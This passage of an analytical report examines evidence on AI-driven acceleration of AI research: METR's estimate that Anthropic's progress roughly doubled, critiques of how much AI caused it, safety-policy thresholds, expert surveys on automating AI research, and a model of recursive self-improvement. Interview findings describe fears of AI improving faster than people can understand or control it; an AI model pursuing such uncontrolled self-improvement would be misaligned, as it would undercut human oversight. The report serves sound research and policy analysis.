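| 100 | 50% | 12% |
| 110 | 73% | 27% |
| 120 | 88% | 50% |
| 130 | 95% | 73% |
| 140 | 98% | 88% |

An improvement from 130 to 140 barely changes a model's score on the easy benchmark but clearly raises it on the hard one. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, as long as other models have been tested on enough of them to link the benchmarks together.

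The measurement's weak point is its estimate of how much harder one benchmark is than another. Suppose a company's best model rises from 50% to 73% on an easy benchmark in one year, which corresponds to a rise in ability from 100 to 110 points. A year later, its successor scores 73% on a benchmark estimated to be 20 points harder, which puts it at 130. The yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20. But if few models have been tested on both benchmarks, nobody knows exactly how much harder the second one is. If the true difference is 15 points, the successor is at 125 and progress is only 1.5 times as fast as the year before. If the difference is 25 points, progress is 2.5 times as fast.

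### Estimating a change of slope

Analysts look for acceleration by plotting the scores against time and fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterward, the ratio would be 1.9.

Two straight lines are only one way to describe a trend, and Epoch AI compares seven in its own tests for acceleration: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and for all others, a line with one break, and four curves that bend upward at different rates. Epoch AI prefers the line with a break to the single line only if the break improves the fit by enough to justify the extra complexity.

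A one-time jump in scores can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds an extra 5. Progress that year is 1.5 times the usual pace. If nothing else changes, scores rise by only the usual 10 points the next year, and the two-year average falls to 1.25 times the usual pace, whereas a lasting acceleration would have kept it at 1.5.

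Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress made one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that its rate didn't change before or after. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend and raised the slope ratio to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that unreleased models have no launch date, so METR noted when each one became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

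### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, headcount, how staff used AI and each main stage of training. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's test results.

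METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

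METR alone decided the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. The deletions include key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say where a deletion mattered to its findings. It wrote that readers have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the deletions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

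The full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it.

### About twice the earlier pace

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

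The interval understates the real uncertainty because it reflects only the imprecision of each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The ratio also depends on how the difficulty of tasks is assumed to be distributed, which is another form of the problem of distance between benchmarks. Other assumptions give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

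The ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which would mean less than half as much extra progress. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case some of the later rise is only a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is a less reliable measure of Anthropic's real pace.

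Most of METR's team concluded, partly from the index and partly from the deleted evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Many informed people had expected a smaller speed-up, which makes it less likely that wishful thinking shaped how the data were read. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

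The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal. Higher benchmark scores may not carry over to work without clear answers, as the agents' failures on open research questions suggest.

Revenue is one measure of AI progress that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but its growth also has to be interpreted carefully. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing 10-fold a year compared with OpenAI's 3- to 4-fold, had become a bigger part of the total.

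### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A faster pace could have many causes, including more staff, more chips, better training data or a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It believes AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but that other factors played a large part in the first months of the acceleration, in late 2025.

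The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders can't tell how METR weighed such accounts, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence METR used to choose between explanations.

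Taken literally, the estimate means that Anthropic would have sped up a little even without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, each year brings an extra 0.9 years of progress at the old pace. AI accounts for 0.72 years of that, so without AI the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one.

So far, AI contributes mainly by helping people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

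### The part played by research compute

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out the chips used to test research ideas. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of those chips, because each one now tests better-prepared experiments.

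Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula with its central exponents. If AI doubles what researchers can do and compute stays the same, research goes 1.46 times as fast. But another chip is then worth more to the company than it costs. If the price of chips stays constant, the company does best to keep buying until compute has also doubled, which speeds up research by another factor of 1.37, to twice its original speed.

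On a logarithmic scale, AI assistance accounts for 55% of this joint effect and the added compute for 45%. Tadepalli treats METR's 80% as the joint effect, which makes AI's own share of the acceleration 44% and research compute's share 36%. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), Barlark's AI-written summary of the argument, attributes the remaining 20% to other causes.

The argument is based on how an efficient company would behave. Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's research compute, and Anthropic has not published any. Research compute would also need to have grown faster than before, since it was already increasing in 2024 and growth at the old rate would only have sustained the old pace of progress.

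Tadepalli concedes that the price of compute probably isn't constant. Anthropic has to find extra chips on the market or take them from training and customers, and both options become more expensive the more chips it needs.

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip each time research compute doubles | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
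| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

AI's share is therefore below half only if the cost of an extra chip barely rises as the company uses more of them, by less than 15% per doubling. But Tadepalli is right that the cost would have to climb very steeply before research compute stopped mattering. Some of the staff METR interviewed described labor and compute as complements. If they are, AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even when the cost of an extra chip quadruples with each doubling.

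Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its chips. But AI would supply 80% of the joint effect only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company that competes on how it uses its compute. AI's share could also reach 80% if the labor exponent were well above 0.55, but AI companies spend less on staff than on research computing, which suggests a lower exponent and an even smaller share for AI.

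The best defense of METR's figure comes from Tadepalli, who suggests that METR may have counted the added compute as an effect of AI, since Anthropic had reason to buy it only once AI had made its researchers faster. Without AI, Anthropic would have lost both the gain from AI assistance and the gain from added compute, so 80% could be the right estimate of how much slower it would be without AI. The 44% is an estimate of how much AI would have achieved with no extra chips. Regulators considering a limit on research compute need this second figure. Forecasters need it too, because a speed-up that depends on ever more chips can continue only as long as the supply of chips grows.

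### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the deleted evidence, used its result to estimate how much AI has raised researchers' productivity. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, Cotra calculates, it must have made researchers about 10 times as productive. The calculation has three steps.

The first step removes the contribution of larger training runs. If better methods account for two-thirds of progress, which is Greenblatt's figure, research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 3 times as fast if they account for half. Cotra lowers this range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

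The second step converts the pace of research into the speed of labor. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are equally important, so the labor uplift is the square of the research speed-up, or between 4 and 9. This is close to Kwa's guess that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace of research alone. Their conclusions differ mostly because of the other two steps.

Both steps depend on inputs that METR's results leave open.

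| Assumption | Research speed-up | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles overall progress | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| Overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.3 to 6 |
| Overall pace is 1.4 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
| AI doubles overall progress, and research compute grows in step with labor | 2.5 to 3 | 2.5 to 3 |

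The last row connects Cotra's calculation with Tadepalli's objection. Squaring the research speed-up makes sense only if AI-assisted researchers have no more chips than they would have had without AI. If Anthropic expanded its research compute as fast as AI raised its researchers' productivity, an uplift of 2.5 to 3 would explain all of the acceleration. That is about what Kwa estimated in July from code output.

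The third step raises the estimate from between 4 and 9 to about 10. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and normally a growing staff and more chips make up for the increasing difficulty. When the pace of progress doubles, the difficulty rises twice as fast but hiring does not speed up to match. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift needed to maintain the new pace keeps growing.

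Cotra presents this step as a rough judgment, but it can be calculated from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, which are 2.3-fold a year for staff and 3.7-fold for compute spending. Suppose that growth at those rates was just enough to keep research at a steady pace, and that research then doubled in speed. After six months, the researchers would face problems they would otherwise have reached after a year, but with six months' less growth in staff and chips. With Cotra's equal exponents, the labor uplift needed to maintain the doubled speed rises from 4 at the start to about 7 after three months, 12 after six months and 34 after a year.

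Cotra's 10 therefore fits a period of about five months in which AI was responsible for doubling the speed of research, and METR thinks other causes were more important in late 2025. If AI had been responsible for the whole year, the uplift would have to be far above anything Anthropic's staff report. Improvements also may not have been getting harder to find as quickly as these growth rates imply, in which case the third step adds little.

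Cotra takes some reassurance from the 12-fold speedup that staff report. That figure is the average from informal Slack polls, in which people used emoji reactions to say how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and it is a different quantity from the serial labor uplift that Cotra calculated.

### Anthropic's threshold

The measurement matters to Anthropic because the version of its safety policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarizes it, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating that research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

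This test is broader than asking whether AI could replace an entry-level researcher, a test that METR (2026) had found too narrow in its review of the February risk report.

Other companies have set different thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework put its highest level for self-improvement at fully automated research. One sign of reaching that level would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that a similar improvement took in 2024, for several months running. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year described a level at which AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates, but gave no number. A pace of 1.9 times would be far below OpenAI's threshold and arguably above Google DeepMind's.

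The estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold of 2 that small choices decide the outcome. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. From the private data, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

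In its review of that report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

The assessment doesn't quite establish that. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI made a large contribution. If the fastest such period was 20% quicker than METR's average, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6. METR's main figure also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities overall. The second condition, as Cotra describes it, sets no minimum for AI's share, so it is unclear whether the 44% from Tadepalli's calculation is enough.

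Anthropic settled the matter on other grounds. In early November, it warned in its investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended version that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not believe that model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

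A threshold based on expected progress can give earlier warning than one that requires a measured doubling. METR needed about a year of model scores to detect the change in slope, and even then the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and Anthropic removed the details of its forecasts from METR's assessment.

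## Asking experts when AI research will be automated

In a forecasting survey, people predict when AI will be able to do something it can't yet do, such as the whole job of an AI researcher, whereas in a staff productivity survey they report how much AI helps with their current work. A company can check those reports within weeks by measuring the work, but nobody can check a forecast for 2050 until about then. Whoever runs a forecasting survey also has to combine hundreds of conflicting guesses into a single date, and that date depends on how they combine them.

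### From many guesses to one year

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known of these surveys. In October 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and (for most milestones) 50 years.

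AI Impacts fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to get that person's probability for every year. It then averaged all the curves. The "median year" in its results is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

That year can be much later than a typical respondent's answer. Suppose seven out of ten people see a 50% chance within 20 years, and their remaining doubt halves every 20 years after that. The other three write "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. The median answer is 20 years, but the average curve takes 36 years to reach 50%, because the seven must reach 71% first. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgment calls.

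Experts' answers also depend on the form of the question. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to give either years for fixed probabilities or probabilities for fixed years, so the two groups should have held the same views on average. For AI that could do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

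The wording of the milestone made an even larger difference. When 1,714 respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, their median year was 2047. Another 774 forecast the same for every occupation, and their median year was 2116. The date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, even though the two should be close because occupations consist of tasks.

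Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The people asked about occupations had first considered four specific jobs and one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about a job that hard to automate may have pushed their dates back. Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

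Respondents expected AI researcher, one of the four specific jobs, to become fully automatable later than 2047, their forecast for AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such AI could also do every task in an AI researcher's job. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, which includes their own. They may understand the difficulty of their job better than outsiders do, or they may overestimate it.

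Their forecasts for the job also changed quickly. Among people who were given fixed probabilities and asked by what year automation would reach each one, the expected wait was about 22 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 9 to 35). Forecasts that can change this much in 14 months are a poor basis for planning.

Respondents expected AI to do many individual tasks much sooner. They gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing 33 of the 39 listed tasks within ten years, including fine-tuning a language model from a one-sentence request. The six exceptions included replicating a published machine learning study and carrying out a new one good enough for a leading conference.

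In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, a very fast form of recursive self-improvement. It presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% put the chance at about even, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Other respondents estimated the chance of a dramatic speed-up, such as a tenfold one, after AI could do every task. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Both questions assume that AI has already taken over research or every task, so the answers don't show when experts expect that to happen.

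The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because its respondents had not seen today's coding agents. Katja Grace, who leads it, ran another wave in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the results were "coming soon" (Grace 2025, *FAQ*), but that post was still the newest on AI Impacts' blog in May 2026.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a more recent source of forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts). In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, AI would have to outperform that professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the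 cost of human labor.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume that AI reaches the milestone before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

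| Survey | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

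The year 2047 appears in both groups' forecasts, but the groups were forecasting different milestones, so the match doesn't mean that they agree. The panel's milestone leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, which makes it easier to reach than AI that does every task more cheaply than people. But it requires better performance, and it counts as reached only when more than half of the panelists agree that it has been.

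None of these dates is a forecast for AI research alone. Most AI research happens on computers, so AI could automate it long before it outperformed the best tenth of lawyers and accountants. The panel's definition also allows AI to fail at 10% of the tasks in each occupation. For an AI researcher, the failed tasks could include choosing which ideas to test, and the value of the other tasks depends on that choice.

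Forecasts about what a panel will say are easy to misread. In an earlier wave, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a probability. But panelists who were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also answer 23%, even though they were sure that most of the panel would choose another. The institute corrected its wording after criticism. A comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a separate problem: even the panel's baseline scenario assumed very fast progress, so panelists who expected slower progress had no scenario that matched.

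A single median also hides how much the panelists differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

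### Interviews with 25 researchers

An interviewer can find out why people expect what they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

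Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most worried more about everything speeding up at once than about any one harm. In 18 interviews, people said automated research would make other AI risks worse. In 17, they feared that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it.

Many of the same people doubted that progress would become explosive. Sixteen expressed some skepticism, although only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, a later essay about the interviews, writes that the dispute was over the word "recursive". The interviewees accepted that AI can help to improve AI, but disagreed about whether and how soon the improvements would compound.

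Of the 21 experts who gave a clear view on the path to automated research, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most company researchers held this view, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the need for a breakthrough in memory or creativity. A professor who expected the trends to continue described research as a huge search through possible settings, which AI could carry out with enough computing power. A doctoral student who expected obstacles argued that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change the field, so there is little to train a model on.

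The company researchers said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged this. Some academics said their culture rewards criticism and that raising the subject could damage a reputation. Field lists three explanations interviewees gave for the divide: people who believe in fast progress join the companies, company staff have watched their own models exceed expectations, and companies have a financial interest in exaggerating.

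The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be taken as the share of AI researchers who hold this view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. They found seven of the participants through literature searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through research workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts, some from a training program in AI safety. They did look for people who disagreed with one another, but even a random sample of 25 would only narrow the share to between about 61% and 91%.

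The interviewers had also presented the study's definition of an intelligence explosion and asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast automated research, before asking about risk. Claude then sorted the answers into the categories used in the paper's charts, including the chart on risk. One author did the rest of the coding alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

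### Milestones reached since the interviews

The interviewees did not give probabilities for set dates, so their answers can't be scored as forecasts. They did name events that would show automated research was close. In August 2026, Field reported that AI had reached several of these, including top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and new systems for autonomous research. The company Sakana's "AI Scientist" had produced workshop papers that passed peer review, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built an agent that edits training code, trains a model, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process.

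The Olympiad is weak evidence of progress since the interviews, because AI had already reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the month before they began. The table compares some of the milestones with results up to November 2026.

| Milestone named by an interviewee | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 40 hours | Roughly reached: METR puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about a work week |
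| A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity | Disputed: Anthropic's staff informally report 12-fold, but other estimates are mostly lower |
| A new post-training method that works in a large model | Not shown: models that didn't already know the human method fell far short of it in Epoch AI's invention test |
| Better judgment of research ideas in unfamiliar fields | Not shown: the newest models score near or below chance on the TASTE test |

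The first milestone arrived early. One company researcher expected the time horizon to double every four months and thought it might take another five doublings to reach 40 hours, which would have put it in the spring of 2027. The milestones AI has not clearly reached concern ideas and judgment. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already generate many ideas.

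### The accuracy of past forecasts

In recent years, experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI experts gave an 8.6% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, which is stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one unlikely event would be.

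The panel later made a similar mistake about programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard coding problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had together solved three. This was a smaller advance than it sounds, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

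In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the panel was still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the year-end forecast. The forecast implied that horizons would double about every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, so the experts seem to have extended that older, slower trend. At the four-month pace that some analysts had found since 2024, the year-end figure would have been about 6.4 hours.

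They also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters expected it by 2028. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached it. Its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and a model's 50% horizon is usually about five times its 80% horizon, which would suggest an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 also expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. In the 2025 panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

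Not all errors have been in the same direction. AI Impacts asked about 18 of its tasks in 2016, and later respondents gave later dates for 15 of them, which suggests that the first group was too optimistic. Forecasters can also do well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that the website AI Digest ran on the year ahead. On average, those forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Many of them probably followed AI closely, since they chose to take a survey about it.

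Moving every date earlier to correct for these errors would be a mistake, because the forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly about tests with clear answers, on which AI does much better than on open-ended research. Someone who underestimated progress on coding problems may still be right about how long it will take to automate a research team.

### Who answers, and what shapes their views

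About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey. The group tried to limit bias by paying $50, sending several reminders and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also looked up a sample of the people who had not answered, and found that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. If company researchers expect faster progress, as they did in Field's interviews, the survey's dates may be too late. But Grace and colleagues found no clear association between most of the characteristics they checked and people's answers.

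The respondents knew a lot about AI, but only 7.6% had given a great deal of thought to when it would match people at every task, and the whole survey took about 16 minutes. The 2026 panel's weakness is that much of its expertise lies outside AI research. In a 2025 wave, 60 of its 277 experts were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks, while 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

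Money and reputation can influence both groups' answers. Company researchers benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and academics may lose standing if they predict it. In 2026, 1,224 AI company employees signed a statement saying that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". Hype alone doesn't easily explain this, because they were asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing that work, which could delay their own employers' products.

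People can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there didn't believe in an intelligence explosion, and others who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread skepticism. Yet in the 2023 survey, respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected AI to match people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The questions differed, but a few interviews are weak evidence of what a whole country's researchers believe.

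Surveying more experts doesn't help if they all rely on the same evidence. In surveys from 2016 to 2022, including one from 2019 described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers predicted roughly human-level AI in 2060 or 2061. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the predicted date moved to 2047. Many of Field's interviewees cited the same METR time horizons that forecasters already use, so a forecast based on both the horizons and the experts' opinions would partly count the same evidence twice.

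A shared error can make the average of many estimates much less accurate. Suppose each person's estimate is typically off by 20 years. If the errors were independent, the average of 1,714 estimates would typically be off by about six months. If half of the variance came from a shared error, the average would typically be off by about 14 years, and adding more people would hardly improve it.

### What researchers know that tests don't measure

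The argument for asking AI researchers anyway is that they know things benchmarks don't measure, such as which experiments failed, which tasks they still don't trust to an agent, and how their company plans to use its chips. They also use new models before outsiders do. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only four expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, outside evaluators will test weaker models than the ones that matter most.

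Researchers' explanations have also held up better than survey respondents' predicted dates. In 2025, Field's interviewees expected coding to improve first and judgment to lag, which agrees with later test results. One company researcher thought the decisive threshold was a model's ability to evaluate and rank its own answers, because human time would then no longer be needed. A time horizon wouldn't measure this ability directly, but a company could test it.

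Grace makes a more modest case for surveys. Any AI policy depends on a guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the policymaker's unstated ones. Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates that should prompt closer analysis rather than as numbers to act on.

Researchers could learn more from experts by asking more precise questions. If a question uses the term "full automation", each respondent has to decide how much human involvement that still allows. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, instead defines its coding milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much progress would speed up in several hypothetical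 situations. Such questions separate disagreement about what AI will be able to do from disagreement about what would happen as a result.

Company researchers could also forecast events a few months away, such as whether an agent will choose most of their team's experiments by a given date. Asking them repeatedly would soon show whose forecasts to trust. Field proposes that CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, regularly interview researchers at the leading companies and keep their names secret, so that officials could learn what staff expect independently of their employers' public statements.

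## What the evidence implies for recursive self-improvement timelines

Forecasters can model the feedback loop and estimate its parts from evidence rather than ask experts for a date. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any loop in which AI helps to build better AI. People may still do nearly all the work or none of it, and progress may explode, settle at a multiple of its old pace or soon fizzle out. By that definition, the loop is already running at the leading companies. Forecasters disagree about when AI could run it without people and whether progress would then keep speeding up.

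### A model of the loop

The standard model starts at full automation, when AI does all the research, and assumes a fixed number of chips. Progress then has to come from software efficiency, the amount of capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. But further improvements also get harder to find.

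The returns to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). To double efficiency, cumulative effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes that many times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, so

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2.

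At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the workforce also doubles, so the pace stays the same. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, and the doubled workforce finishes it in 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency.

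| Doubling | Months at r = 1.2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Fifth | 2.8 | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| Tenth | 1.6 | 4.5 | 65 |

In their September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues use a more general version of the model. Software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is research effort, λ is how much extra output comes from having more researchers at once, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, or λ/β, is above 1. The table above uses λ = 1.

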